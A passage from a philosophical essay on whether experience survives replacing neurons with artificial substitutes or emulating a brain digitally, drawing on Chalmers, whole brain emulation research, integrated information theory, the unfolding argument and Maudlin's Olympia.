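Pelczar would reply that the judgments survive because they depend only on outward behavior. He therefore needs his theory of belief to extend his conclusion about experience to Blockhead, and doubts about that theory also count against the conclusion. A reader who is certain that a lookup table feels nothing could instead accept his theory of belief and reject the premise about introspection, but that would undermine Chalmers's arguments too.

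The objection about judgment suggests improving Chalmers's clause: the description should be fine enough to determine the steps by which a subject comes to judge what they are experiencing, as well as what they say and do. This rules out treating the brain as a single component, but it may not require describing individual neurons. If the internal details of a thousand-neuron circuit make no difference to how judgments arise, any device that exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain could replace it. A patient who relied only on the replacement arguments would therefore have little reason to insist on a separate chip for every neuron, but good reason to refuse a single box that merely produced the right outputs.

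## How much of a neuron must the substitute reproduce?

Each of Chalmers's chips has to affect its neighbors exactly as the old neuron did. If neurons affected each other only by firing, sending brief electrical pulses along their output fibers, the chip would need only some wires and a rule for when to fire. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Neuron Doctrine" for the view that firing is the only brain activity needed to explain thought and consciousness. But neurons do much more than fire, and several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that any chip could take over their other functions.

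### Besides firing

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. Unlike an all-or-nothing pulse, the voltage in a dendrite can rise a little or a lot, and inputs that arrive close together can strengthen or cancel each other before they reach the cell body. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) cites evidence that parts of one dendritic tree can work like small neural networks. If so, a chip that only added up its inputs and fired above a threshold would often fire at the wrong time.

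When a pulse reaches the end of a fiber, the cell usually releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap called the synapse to reach the next cell. Sandberg and Bostrom count about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which change how cells respond to other signals. Some of these chemicals spread well beyond the synapse. In simulations, dopamine from a single release was detectable 20 micrometers away. The gas nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and can travel ten times as far, so a neuron can affect cells it isn't connected to.

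Other processes are slower. To make lasting changes in its synapses, a neuron has to change its gene expression, making more of some proteins and less of others over minutes or hours. It also has to produce energy, repair itself and remove waste. Glial cells respond to neuromodulators and release transmitters that can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, typically over seconds.

Neurons also affect each other through the electric fields around them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to matter only in a few places, partly because ordinary external fields have little effect on the nervous system. Campero and colleagues describe more recent research suggesting that fields matter more. Earl Miller's laboratory found that the neurons that maintain a memory vary from trial to trial, and Miller argues that the electric field stays stable.

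A chip needs to change over the following hours and respond to glia as the neuron would have, but it doesn't need genes or glia of its own. If fields carry signals, it also has to produce the right field wherever living cells would detect it. Johnjoe McFadden makes the stronger claim that consciousness depends on the field itself. If he is right, a chip could reproduce every effect of the field on other cells and still lack what consciousness depends on. Organizational invariance would then be false, whereas the other items on the list only make the organization harder to copy.

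### Eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, the project of scanning a particular brain and running a software model of it. The report distinguishes eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
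|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and the operations on it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual pulses and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
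| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes are in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behavior of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

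In an informal poll, most participants guessed that emulation would require a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and internal chemistry contribute. These guesses are nearly two decades old, and the thirteen participants included three philosophers and an economist.

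The poll participants were also guessing what it would take to reproduce the brain's activity and behavior, not consciousness. The report lists several standards of success, from a complete inventory of parts to an emulation that has the original person's experiences, but it sets aside those that involve minds and personal identity.

One participant, Randal Koene, later said that the report was not really a roadmap. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objects that it concentrates on collecting data about structure and neglects system identification, the task of working out the rules of a system whose insides are unknown. He considers this task fundamental to choosing a level. For example, some synapses are "silent", with no working receptors of one important type, but look the same as active ones under an electron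 microscope, so a scan could record the shape of every synapse without showing which ones work.

Later research has not narrowed the range much. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) says that a central question, which biological details are necessary, remains unresolved. Some experts it cites would copy the brain neuron by neuron, while others think a copy might need individual molecules and the shapes they fold into. A model at the most demanding end of the report's own scale includes a complete and verified wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, several interacting systems of neuromodulators, and time steps of a microsecond or less. No existing model comes close to scoring well on every dimension, and most leave out neuromodulation almost entirely. Like the earlier report, this one does not address consciousness.

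Experiments on the worm *C. elegans* suggest that even a first attempt at a substitute would need to include neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues note that worms bred to lack particular neuropeptides, a large family of neuromodulators, show many behavioral defects. Cells have no specific mechanism for clearing neuropeptides, which can therefore keep affecting other cells for as long as a behavior lasts. Researchers know of more than a hundred neuropeptides in the zebrafish brain, but they have sensors for only a few of the brain's chemical signals.

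### Can something simpler do the same job?

We cannot determine how much of a neuron a substitute must reproduce just by listing what happens in one. Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron models, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, shows that more biological detail does not always give more lifelike firing. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels, reproduces 19 recognized features of neural firing and takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond. Izhikevich's own model, whose variables do not correspond to ion channels, reproduces 21 features with 13 operations per millisecond. However, the comparison covers only the cell body and leaves out the dendrites and synapses, where much of the complexity is.

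David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London included the dendrites in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict from those signals, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. This took networks five to eight layers deep. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which are channels that respond both to a transmitter and to the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

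So one neuron is far more complicated than the units of an ordinary artificial network, mainly because of what its dendrites do. But the result also supports Chalmers, because a network with none of the cell's parts learned to do almost exactly what the cell did. However, the cell was a model at about level 5, without gene expression or lasting changes in its synapses, so the study can't show that a network could do everything a living neuron does.

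A neuron's properties can also vary widely without affecting what its circuit does. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a small circuit that drives a three-phase rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of these, roughly 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real lobsters, and some of the successful circuits differed greatly in their channels and synapses.

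A substitute for such a circuit would not need to copy every value exactly. But a copy with different values might behave differently if the water warmed or a neuromodulator arrived, even if its ordinary rhythm matched the original's. Chalmers's isomorphs have to match in all possible circumstances, so the 450,000 circuits are not isomorphs of each other just because they share a rhythm. Because 98 percent of the combinations failed, the study also doesn't show that the values are unimportant.

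Researchers have already put artificial neurons into this kind of circuit. For *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron that reproduced the firing patterns of cells in the lobster's stomach circuit, and connected it to living cells through an artificial synapse that passed current in both directions. The living cells had been isolated and had lost their normal rhythm, but the mixed circuit produced it again.

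This experiment comes closer than the others to the first step of Chalmers's series. It shows that living neurons can work with an electronic one, at least in a small circuit with a repetitive task. But the device exchanged only electric current with its neighbors and released no neuromodulators. The experiment also didn't test whether the device could learn or keep working for months.

Models of whole brains leave out even more. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fruit fly's brain using a wiring diagram of about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells. When the researchers activated the sugar-tasting cells in the model, it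 correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and help start feeding. It also predicted parts of the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

That is surprisingly good for a model at about level 4 with no neuromodulators and no learning. It suggests that the wiring alone determines much of what happens between a taste and a movement. But a hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a well-fed one, and the model doesn't represent hunger. The fly's wiring diagram now covers the whole central nervous system of a male, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, so later models can follow signals further toward the muscles, though the diagram still doesn't supply the missing chemistry.

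Even coarser models of young zebrafish have succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Vishwanathan and colleagues of the circuit that holds the eyes in position. The model represents each neuron only by its firing rate and is based on about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues used a few units, each standing for a whole population of neurons, to control a simulated fish and a robot. Both could hold their position in moving water by sight alone.

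These successes depend on what the researchers chose to test. Whole-brain recordings in zebrafish usually measure each cell's calcium level about once a second. But when two neurons fire less than five milliseconds apart, the order in which they fire can strengthen or weaken a synapse. A model could mistime every pulse and still match such a recording. Most of the tests also cover a single behavior over a short time, so they would not reveal processes that matter only for mood, sleep or remembering something a week later.

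The experiments support the premise that Chalmers's chips are possible for the electrical part of a neuron's work, but so far they provide little evidence about the chemical part. None of them measures experience. We don't know whether a fruit fly has any, and nobody supposes that three cells from a lobster's stomach do.

### Could the only substitute for a neuron be a neuron?

Rosa Cao argues in a 2022 paper, *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, that the chemical part cannot be separated from the rest. A thing's function limits what it can be made of. A bicycle chain has to be strong and flexible, so it can't be made of Swiss cheese. According to Campero and colleagues, Cao thinks a neuron's function is far more demanding than a chain's. A replacement would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary across its surface and with its history. It would also have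 to keep rebuilding itself in ways that change when it fires and what it releases. Cao concludes that the laws of nature, not just current technology, limit what could do this.

In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean suspects that an engineer who tried to build the chip anyway would end up building a neuron. The chip would need detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter all over its surface, because where a molecule lands affects how the cell responds. It would have to calculate the consequences as fast as the neuron would, while fitting into the same space. It would also have to release neurotransmitters, and it could maintain its supply of raw materials only by recycling the molecules it receives. The real chemical reactions would then be taking place inside the chip, so there would be no reason to simulate them as well.

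Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), emphasizes that the parts of cells are a few millionths of a millimeter across and sit in water, where molecules constantly collide with them at random. Cells have to hold themselves together despite these collisions, and the processes that do this overlap with those that send signals. Nitric oxide, for example, helps synapses change when an animal learns, and it also widens blood vessels. Computer chips work in a far more orderly setting, so Godfrey-Smith doubts that they could have the same fine-grained organization as cells.

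The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further. As Campero and colleagues summarize his view, consciousness may depend on the body's need to regulate itself, which shapes living things at every level from the cell upward. On this view, brains have no equivalent of the division between software and hardware. Seth defends a similar position in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). One of his examples is the hypothesis that neurons sometimes fire to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism. If so, even a neuron's firing depends partly on its chemistry.

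One claim is that a neuron's chemistry affects the signals it sends, so a substitute that ignores the chemistry will send the wrong signals. The experiments with neuropeptides show that this is true of at least some chemistry. A separate claim is that the chemistry matters for experience apart from its effects on signals. If a neuron fires to deal with metabolic by-products, a chip can track how much the neuron would have accumulated and fire when the total gets too high. The chip then sends the right pulses but has no by-products to clear. Someone who objects that the chip isn't really keeping itself alive is making the second claim, which needs its own argument because difficulties in copying a neuron's signals don't support it.

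McLean's story also moves too quickly from needing real chemicals to needing a real neuron. A printer needs ink, but not a hand, to fill in a missing word in a handwritten letter. A device could likewise store and release dopamine while digital circuits controlled when to release it. McLean concedes in a footnote that engineers might have some freedom to rearrange the internal chemistry, though less than people usually assume. The dispute is about how much freedom they would have, and nobody has tried to build such a device for even one neuron with all its chemical signals.

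### Where old parts meet new ones

Chalmers answers the worry that glia may matter too by having the surgeons replace them as well. The same answer works for anything else that turns out to matter, such as the fluid between cells through which nitric oxide spreads. The surgeons then have more to replace, but the principle is the same.

Chalmers could answer Cao by repeating that silicon devices are irrelevant to the principle if they cannot share the brain's organization. He adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems. An opponent who accepts the principle only for those pairs would be drawing an arbitrary line.

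This protects the principle but makes it a much weaker claim. If the only possible isomorphs of a human brain are made of cells very like ours, organizational invariance implies only that brains with the same organization and nearly the same chemistry have the same experiences, which hardly anyone denies. The fading qualia argument would also lose its series of cases, since neither Joe in the middle nor Robot at the end would be possible.

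The difficulties that Cao and McLean describe are also much greater for some replacements than for others. A chip needs chemical detectors and supplies only where it meets living tissue. Suppose that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in all, and that surgeons replace the neurons in a random order. When a fraction *p* of the neurons are chips, the fraction of synapses that join a chip to a living cell is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This fraction rises from zero to one-half when half the neurons have been replaced, then falls back to zero. Joe's brain would therefore have about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses where chemical signals had to be converted into digital ones or back. Robot's brain would need such conversion only where nerves and blood connect it to the body.

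Surgeons could reduce the number of places where artificial neurons meet real ones by replacing one region at a time, but the number would still be largest somewhere in the middle of the series. So a fully digital brain might be possible even if most of the partly replaced brains were not. A doctor who scanned the whole brain and started up a complete substitute would not need artificial neurons that work with real ones. But the patient could not appeal directly to the fading qualia argument, because it depends on the partly replaced brains.

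Chalmers can reply that the series only has to be naturally possible, and that the parts could be larger than neurons and sit outside the skull, as long as their connections were fast enough. This is a good reply to the objection that the parts wouldn't fit. Cao, however, claims that the laws of nature rule out the parts, and nobody has shown that they do. Campero and colleagues classify the objections of Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Seth as reasons to think digital consciousness unlikely, not as proofs that it is impossible. That seems fair given the evidence so far.

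### Is any level closed?

To copy a brain at a level above basic physics, engineers would need a level whose current state and inputs are enough to determine its next state. Philosophers call such a level causally closed. In the pulse counter, for instance, an "off" unit may be at 0.2 or 0.4 volts, but the next state of the three units is the same either way. We can therefore predict the counter's behavior from the states of its units and the incoming pulses, without knowing the voltages.

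To put this more exactly, let *x* be the complete physical state of a system, *u* its inputs, and *f* the physical rule that gives its next state. Let π(*x*) be the description of that state at some higher level, with the finer details left out. The level is closed if there is a rule *F* such that

π(*f*(*x*, *u*)) = *F*(π(*x*), *u*)

for every *x* and *u*. Two systems that match at this level and receive the same inputs will then still match a moment later, whatever their differences underneath.

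Sandberg and Bostrom list a related idea, scale separation, among the assumptions of brain emulation. A system has scale separation if its large-scale behavior can be predicted without following the small-scale details. Computers have it because engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 well apart. Turbulent fluids lack it, since the large eddies can't be predicted exactly without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that in the brain the separation might occur at the synapse, where a few variables would replace the detailed chemistry, or at the level where chemical concentrations would replace individual molecules. If there is no such level, they say, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

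McLean argues that if the mind is a program, there must be a level above biophysics that is causally closed and contains everything about the mind. He thinks the brain probably has no such level. Engineers build one into computers so that people can load new programs onto them. Brains never load new programs, and keeping hardware and software separate takes energy, so evolution had no reason to separate them. He also points out that both neural firing and the mind are sensitive to details such as the paths of neurotransmitters and the state of a cell's mitochondria, which supply its energy.

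The brain fails the strict test above. Electrically stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom add that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow. Suppose an error of one part in a million in some quantity doubles every ten milliseconds. After 20 doublings, or a fifth of a second, the error is as large as the quantity itself. Any digital copy will start with some small error, so it will not go on thinking exactly what the original would have thought.

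Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to McLean that this is the wrong test, because an algorithm can take random noise as an input. His example is a program that estimates a quantity by repeated random sampling. If the true answer is 8.00, the program might get 7.98 with one series of random numbers and 8.01 with another. If it took its random numbers from a wind gauge, nobody could reproduce a particular run without simulating the atmosphere. But the computer would still be running the same algorithm, and we could understand what it was doing without knowing anything about the wind.

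McLean agreed about the wind. He is worried about systematic influences from lower levels, and said that random noise was never his concern. He contrasts the starting value of a random number generator with a function that the program calls at every step. A description of the program can leave out the starting value and still be good, but it is nearly useless if it leaves out the function. He asks whether the biophysics of a neuron is more like the starting value or the function.

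He had also suggested that lower-level fluctuations are harmless if we can replace them with their average. Byrnes showed that this test is too strict. If every random number between 0 and 1 is replaced with 0.5, the sampling program gives a very wrong answer, even though it works with any good source of random numbers. McLean accepted the example. It suggests a better test, which is to replace the lower-level details with others that have the same statistics. Instead of the equation above, we then require only that the current higher-level state and the inputs determine the *probability* of each possible next state. Sandberg and Bostrom propose something similar, a "softer" kind of emulation in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

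A description that fails this test may need only a few additions. Suppose that unit B of the counter sometimes flips when it shouldn't, and does so more often when the circuit is warm. The three units are no longer a closed description, but adding the temperature may make it closed again. Similarly, a model of the brain that included only firing would fail if dopamine changes how cells respond, and adding the local concentration of dopamine might repair it. Byrnes expects repairs of this kind to succeed. He does not defend the Neuron Doctrine, and he allows that the brain's algorithm may involve dendrites, gene expression and glia, but he denies that the additions will go on until the model contains every atom. He argues that when the brain reliably does something useful, there should be an explanation of how it does so, and that this explanation will leave out most of what the molecules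 are doing.

That is plausible for seeing, remembering and talking, which evolution shaped because they are useful. It also applies to experience if the argument so far is correct and experience depends on the steps by which people perceive and judge. A level that captures those steps would then be fine enough, and noise below it would make no difference. McLean can answer that experience might depend on details that have no use, but he would then face Chalmers's challenge that a person's experience could be changing all the time without the person noticing.

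People stay conscious through a fever, a few drinks or a night without sleep, all of which alter the chemistry of the whole brain. So consciousness cannot require every chemical to be at one exact concentration. But people feel different in these states, so the chemistry does affect what their experience is like. And consciousness can need a chemical process even if it tolerates a range of values, just as the counter needs a voltage but works at either 0.2 or 0.4 volts.

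Any real substitute would therefore be approximate, but Chalmers's principle covers only systems with exactly the same organization. Byrnes imagines that, because of a chance overlap between two groups of neurons, thinking about bananas makes him think of the Red Army once every five years or so. He says he would still be himself if surgeons removed the overlap. But the operation would change his organization, so the principle does not imply that his experience would stay the same, even on days when he never thinks about bananas. To cover such cases, Chalmers would need a further principle, that systems with *nearly* the same organization have nearly the same experiences. McLean acknowledges that his objections are much weaker against the claim that a simulated brain would have similar experiences than against the claim that it would have identical ones.

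Marchal's hypothesis is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that the patient notice no change. Nobody notices losing a few synapses in a day, or a neuron firing slightly early because of a stray molecule. A substitute whose errors were no larger than these would presumably go unnoticed too. On present evidence, it would have to reproduce more than firing, since neuromodulators and lasting changes in synapses have effects that people notice. There is much less evidence that it would have to track individual molecules.

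## Does running a program count as having the same organization?

A digital substitute for a brain could take two forms. In one, a separate chip replaces each neuron, and the chips send signals along the same routes the neurons used. In the other, a single processor works through a stored list of neurons, calculates the next state of each and writes it into memory. Chalmers's fading argument describes the first, but a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would be much closer to the second.

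Even the three-unit pulse counter shows the difference. Suppose a processor simulates it, using one bit of memory for each unit. When the real circuit is at 100 and a pulse arrives, A goes off and B comes on at the same time. The processor has to make these changes one at a time. If it overwrites A first, it then reads A as off, leaves B off and ends at 000 instead of 010. It therefore needs a copy of the old state, and halfway through each round its memory holds a mixture of old and new values. The bits for A and B never affect each other directly, because every influence passes through the processor.

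Such a processor would have to be very fast to simulate a brain in real time. Even with Izhikevich's efficient neuron model, which takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, 10¹¹ neurons would require 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, not counting the synapses. A slower processor could go through the same states, but it couldn't keep up with a living body.

### One worker and a pile of notes

The series in which tiny people replace the neurons and then merge connects the two forms. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers has these people record the neurons' states on slips of paper. When two neighbors merge, the remaining person reads a slip instead of receiving a signal. At the end, one person reads and rewrites a hundred billion slips.

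The last worker is much like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle concludes from this that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, rejects that inference, although he too thinks that running a program is not enough for a mind. If a man worked through a program for a toothache by hand, nobody would expect his tooth to hurt. The toothache, if there was one, would belong to a different subject. So the fact that the worker feels nothing is no evidence that the whole system feels nothing.

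Chalmers attributes the experience to the system of slips, because what is on one slip affects what the worker writes on others. In a computer, the voltages in memory play the role of the slips, and he thinks their causal patterns match those among the neurons.

By the end of the series, though, merging has replaced the separate physical channel for each dependency between two neurons with one worker that they all share. Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes components, states and dependencies but not channels, so merging preserves the organization by that definition, though his critics think the channels matter.

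### Storms and rocks

Searle's best-known objection, made in 1980, is that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave anyone wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to think or feel. Chalmers can answer that wetness depends on water, and a simulation preserves only organization. The example shows that wetness, like digestion, is not an organizational invariant, but it leaves open whether experience is one. This is a good answer, but Chalmers still needs his replacement arguments to give a positive reason for comparing experience with computing rather than with rain.

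Searle's example raises the question of when a machine has an organization and when it merely contains a description of one. A printed list of every neuron's state over an hour describes a brain in detail, but no entry causes another. Hilary Putnam made the problem worse by arguing that almost any object goes through the states of any program if we may label its states as we like. A cooling rock, for example, has eight different temperatures at eight successive moments. If we label them 000, 100, 010 and so on, the rock has "run" the pulse counter.

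Chalmers can exclude the rock because he requires the causal relations to match even for inputs that never arrive. If one pulse had not arrived, the counter would not have advanced, but the rock would have kept cooling. Campero and colleagues note that a sufficiently artificial choice of states might satisfy even this condition. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the computation, which makes such a choice much harder to construct.

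An emulation that gives each neuron its own place in memory seems to pass both tests. If someone changed the voltages that stand for one neuron, the processor would write different values for that neuron's neighbors. On Chalmers's account, then, the serial machine has the organization of a brain rather than just describing it.

### Physical cause and effect

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) implies that this is not enough. Its central quantity, Φ, is roughly the cause-effect power that a system loses when one cuts it where that makes the least difference. In the pulse counter, B and C have no effect on A, so cutting the links from them to A loses nothing, and the counter as a whole has a Φ of zero. In the shift register, influence runs in a loop from A to B to C and back to A, so any cut loses some cause-effect power. One of the pulse-counting circuits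 that Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues analyze in *IIT 4.0* also has no integration as a whole and splits into two smaller systems, each with very little integration.

According to the theory, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than any system that overlaps it. Tononi and Christof Koch expect a conventional computer to break up into many tiny systems, whatever program it runs, because each transistor depends directly on very few others. But *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. On this theory, then, replacing each neuron with a chip that has the right physical connections is more likely to preserve consciousness than running a serial program. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties that matter on this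 theory as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to pairs of small systems built from on/off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. According to the analysis, the two systems have different experiences, whatever function the simulated system performs.

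A machine that simulates the pulse counter shows why the function matters so little. It has three bits for its present state and 24 bits for its rules, arranged in eight rows of three. Each row contains the state that follows one of the eight possible states. When a pulse arrives, the machine finds the row for its present state and copies that row into the state bits. With one set of rows it simulates the counter, and with another it simulates the shift register. The counter and the register differ in which units affect which, but switching the machine from one to the other changes only 12 of the 24 rule bits and none of its wiring. If experience depends on physical connections, it would be surprising if the machine had the experience of whichever circuit it was simulating.

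Chalmers has asked online why IIT does not count the simulated system as a system in its own right. IIT requires comparing descriptions at every level and choosing the one with the most Φ, and a computer that simulates a highly integrated network seems to have a description with high Φ. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level because the links between simulated units all depend on underlying components such as the serial processor.

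That answer needs some defense, because links between neurons also depend on underlying components. A signal crosses a synapse only through a long series of chemical steps. Each synapse has its own chemistry, though, while one processor handles every simulated synapse in turn. This is a real physical difference, but someone who does not already accept IIT may wonder why sharing a processor should eliminate the experience of a headache.

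Some work based on the theory is also more cautious than the usual summary of it. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behavior without having our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) denies that the functions a computer performs make it conscious, but leaves open whether some computers might be conscious because of their physical cause-effect power. Even if some are, they need not have the experiences of the people they simulate.

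### Tononi's twin

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the replacement series to test IIT's claim about computers. Shanahan imagines tiny robots that enter the brain, digitize each neuron's inputs and send them to an external computer. The computer calculates the neuron's response, and the robots deliver it to the remaining cells. The experiment uses an external computer because replacing each neuron with a chip might preserve the feedback connections that give a brain its high Φ. Once the computer has replaced two connected neurons, it also replaces the connection between them. By the end, a program does the work of the whole brain and the robots are hardly needed.

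The subject is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. The resulting person, Twin Tononi, still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He can refuse to believe the scan, conclude that he is not conscious, or give up his view that a simulated brain feels nothing. Shanahan thinks Twin Tononi would give up that view because, like Tononi, he holds that his own consciousness is the one thing he cannot doubt.

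This is no better than Joe's testimony as evidence about what the twin experiences. Shanahan's next case is harder for a supporter of IIT to dismiss, because the biological Tononi has to make a decision. Suppose the procedure is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, and then turns him back. Tononi now seems to remember terrible pain. He could say that the memories are false and that only the remembering hurts. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories of torture erased before he returns to biological form. If IIT is right, he would feel no pain and remember none. Shanahan doubts that any supporter of the theory would accept the offer.

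I suspect he is right about that, but a refusal would show only that people are not certain enough of IIT to stake their own suffering on it. Someone 95 percent sure of the theory would still face a 5 percent chance of being tortured, and could reasonably turn down $10,000. A patient who is 95 percent sure of functionalism would be making the opposite bet by accepting a serial emulation, and would similarly be risking the end of all experience.

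Shanahan also argues that IIT cannot explain how Tononi knows that he is conscious. A machine could in principle calculate its own Φ and announce the result, but no human brain does so. People claim to be conscious because of particular causal chains in their heads, and the same kinds of chains occur in the twin, whose Φ is negligible. A supporter of IIT can reply, as a biological theorist would about Joe, that such claims are reliable in brains, where they accompany high Φ, and unreliable in computers. This reply preserves our self-knowledge, but the supporter must then accept that nothing in introspection responds to the difference in Φ.

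### Could reports ever decide between them?

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues use a similar point to challenge IIT as a science. For any limited period, one can "unfold" a network with feedback into a longer network without any. To unfold the pulse counter for 20 steps, an engineer builds 20 copies of its update circuitry in a row. Each copy receives the input for one step and the previous copy's state, and no signal runs backwards. The unfolded network gives the same outputs, but its Φ is zero because it is purely feedforward. An unfolded brain would likewise give the same reports as the original. If scientists trust both sets of reports, IIT is false, and if they reject the unfolded brain's reports, reports can't support the theory.

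Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized this in *Falsification and Consciousness*. A theory of consciousness predicts a subject's experience from internal data, such as brain activity. Experimenters compare the prediction with what they infer from the subject's reports. If the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same, then for some system the prediction and the inference will conflict. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either all such inferences are wrong or the theory is already false. They call this the substitution argument because it involves replacing one system with another that gives the same reports.

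Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, proves that the substitution argument cannot refute a broad class of functionalist theories on which experience depends only on how a system's overall states follow one another. For example, two artificial neural networks may produce identical outputs with different numbers of hidden units. A theory on which experience depended on the number of hidden units would make conflicting predictions about them, but a functionalist theory of this kind would assign them the same experience.

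However, the theories he protects treat systems as finite-state automata. At that level, the counter and the shift register are the same, and Blockhead may well be the same as a person. Chalmers wanted a finer description, with separate parts that affect one another. His principle avoids the unfolding argument for a different reason. It implies that systems with the same organization have the same experiences, but not that systems with different organizations have different ones. If a functionalist also claims that a lookup table feels nothing, though, the argument applies to that claim. Most people believe that claim, so they already think that evidence about consciousness has to include more than reports. Supporters of IIT can say the same, but they then have to find that other evidence.

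### Could the biology itself contribute?

Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes the computational roles of brain processes from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Block suggests that some of these mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness apart from their computational role. He presents this as an alternative that functionalists have neglected, and doesn't claim to have proved it. Biological naturalists such as Seth make the stronger claim that consciousness is tied to life.

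Block sees a tension between judging unfamiliar cases by roles and judging them by mechanisms. If roles matter most, an artificial system with the right computations is a good candidate for consciousness, and a very simple animal, such as a worm, is a poor one. The ranking reverses if mechanisms matter most, because a worm has neurons and transmitters much like ours, even though it does little with them, while an emulated brain would do everything ours does without neurons.

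The best reply to Block is that we have no evidence about what the mechanisms contribute to consciousness apart from their roles. In every creature we confidently regard as conscious, the mechanisms and their roles occur together. Experiments on people don't separate them, because a drug that changes a neuron's chemistry enough to change experience also changes its signals. If biology contributed something without affecting any signal, we couldn't detect it from anyone's reports, and it wouldn't influence our judgment that we are conscious. A functionalist can fairly ask which biological property Block has in mind and why he picks that one.

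This reply doesn't refute Block, because the roles and mechanisms haven't been separated, so nobody has evidence for the roles alone either. But the reply does mean that his proposal gives a patient a reason for doubt without specifying what a substitute must preserve. If the extra ingredient is unknown, a surgeon could deliberately preserve it only by leaving the neurons in place.

### Olympia

Maudlin raises a difficulty that has nothing to do with neurons or Φ. To exclude the rock, Chalmers and other computationalists require a machine to be ready for inputs that never arrive. Maudlin argues that parts which do nothing can supply this readiness, and that computationalists must then treat those parts as the difference between a toothache and nothing. He sets out three claims and argues that they cannot all be true:

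- *Sufficiency.* For any conscious state, there is a program and a stored input such that every machine that runs the program on that input has the experience while doing so.
- *Necessity.* A system can have the experience only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience.* Two systems that engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it, if they have any.

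He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine whose program produces, say, a toothache. She stores her data in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. We know in advance which troughs she will visit on a particular run, so we can rearrange them in that order and give her a map. If she has to return to an earlier trough, we put a second trough where she needs it and connect the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. Klara now performs the whole computation by moving one trough to the right at each step and sometimes filling or emptying it.

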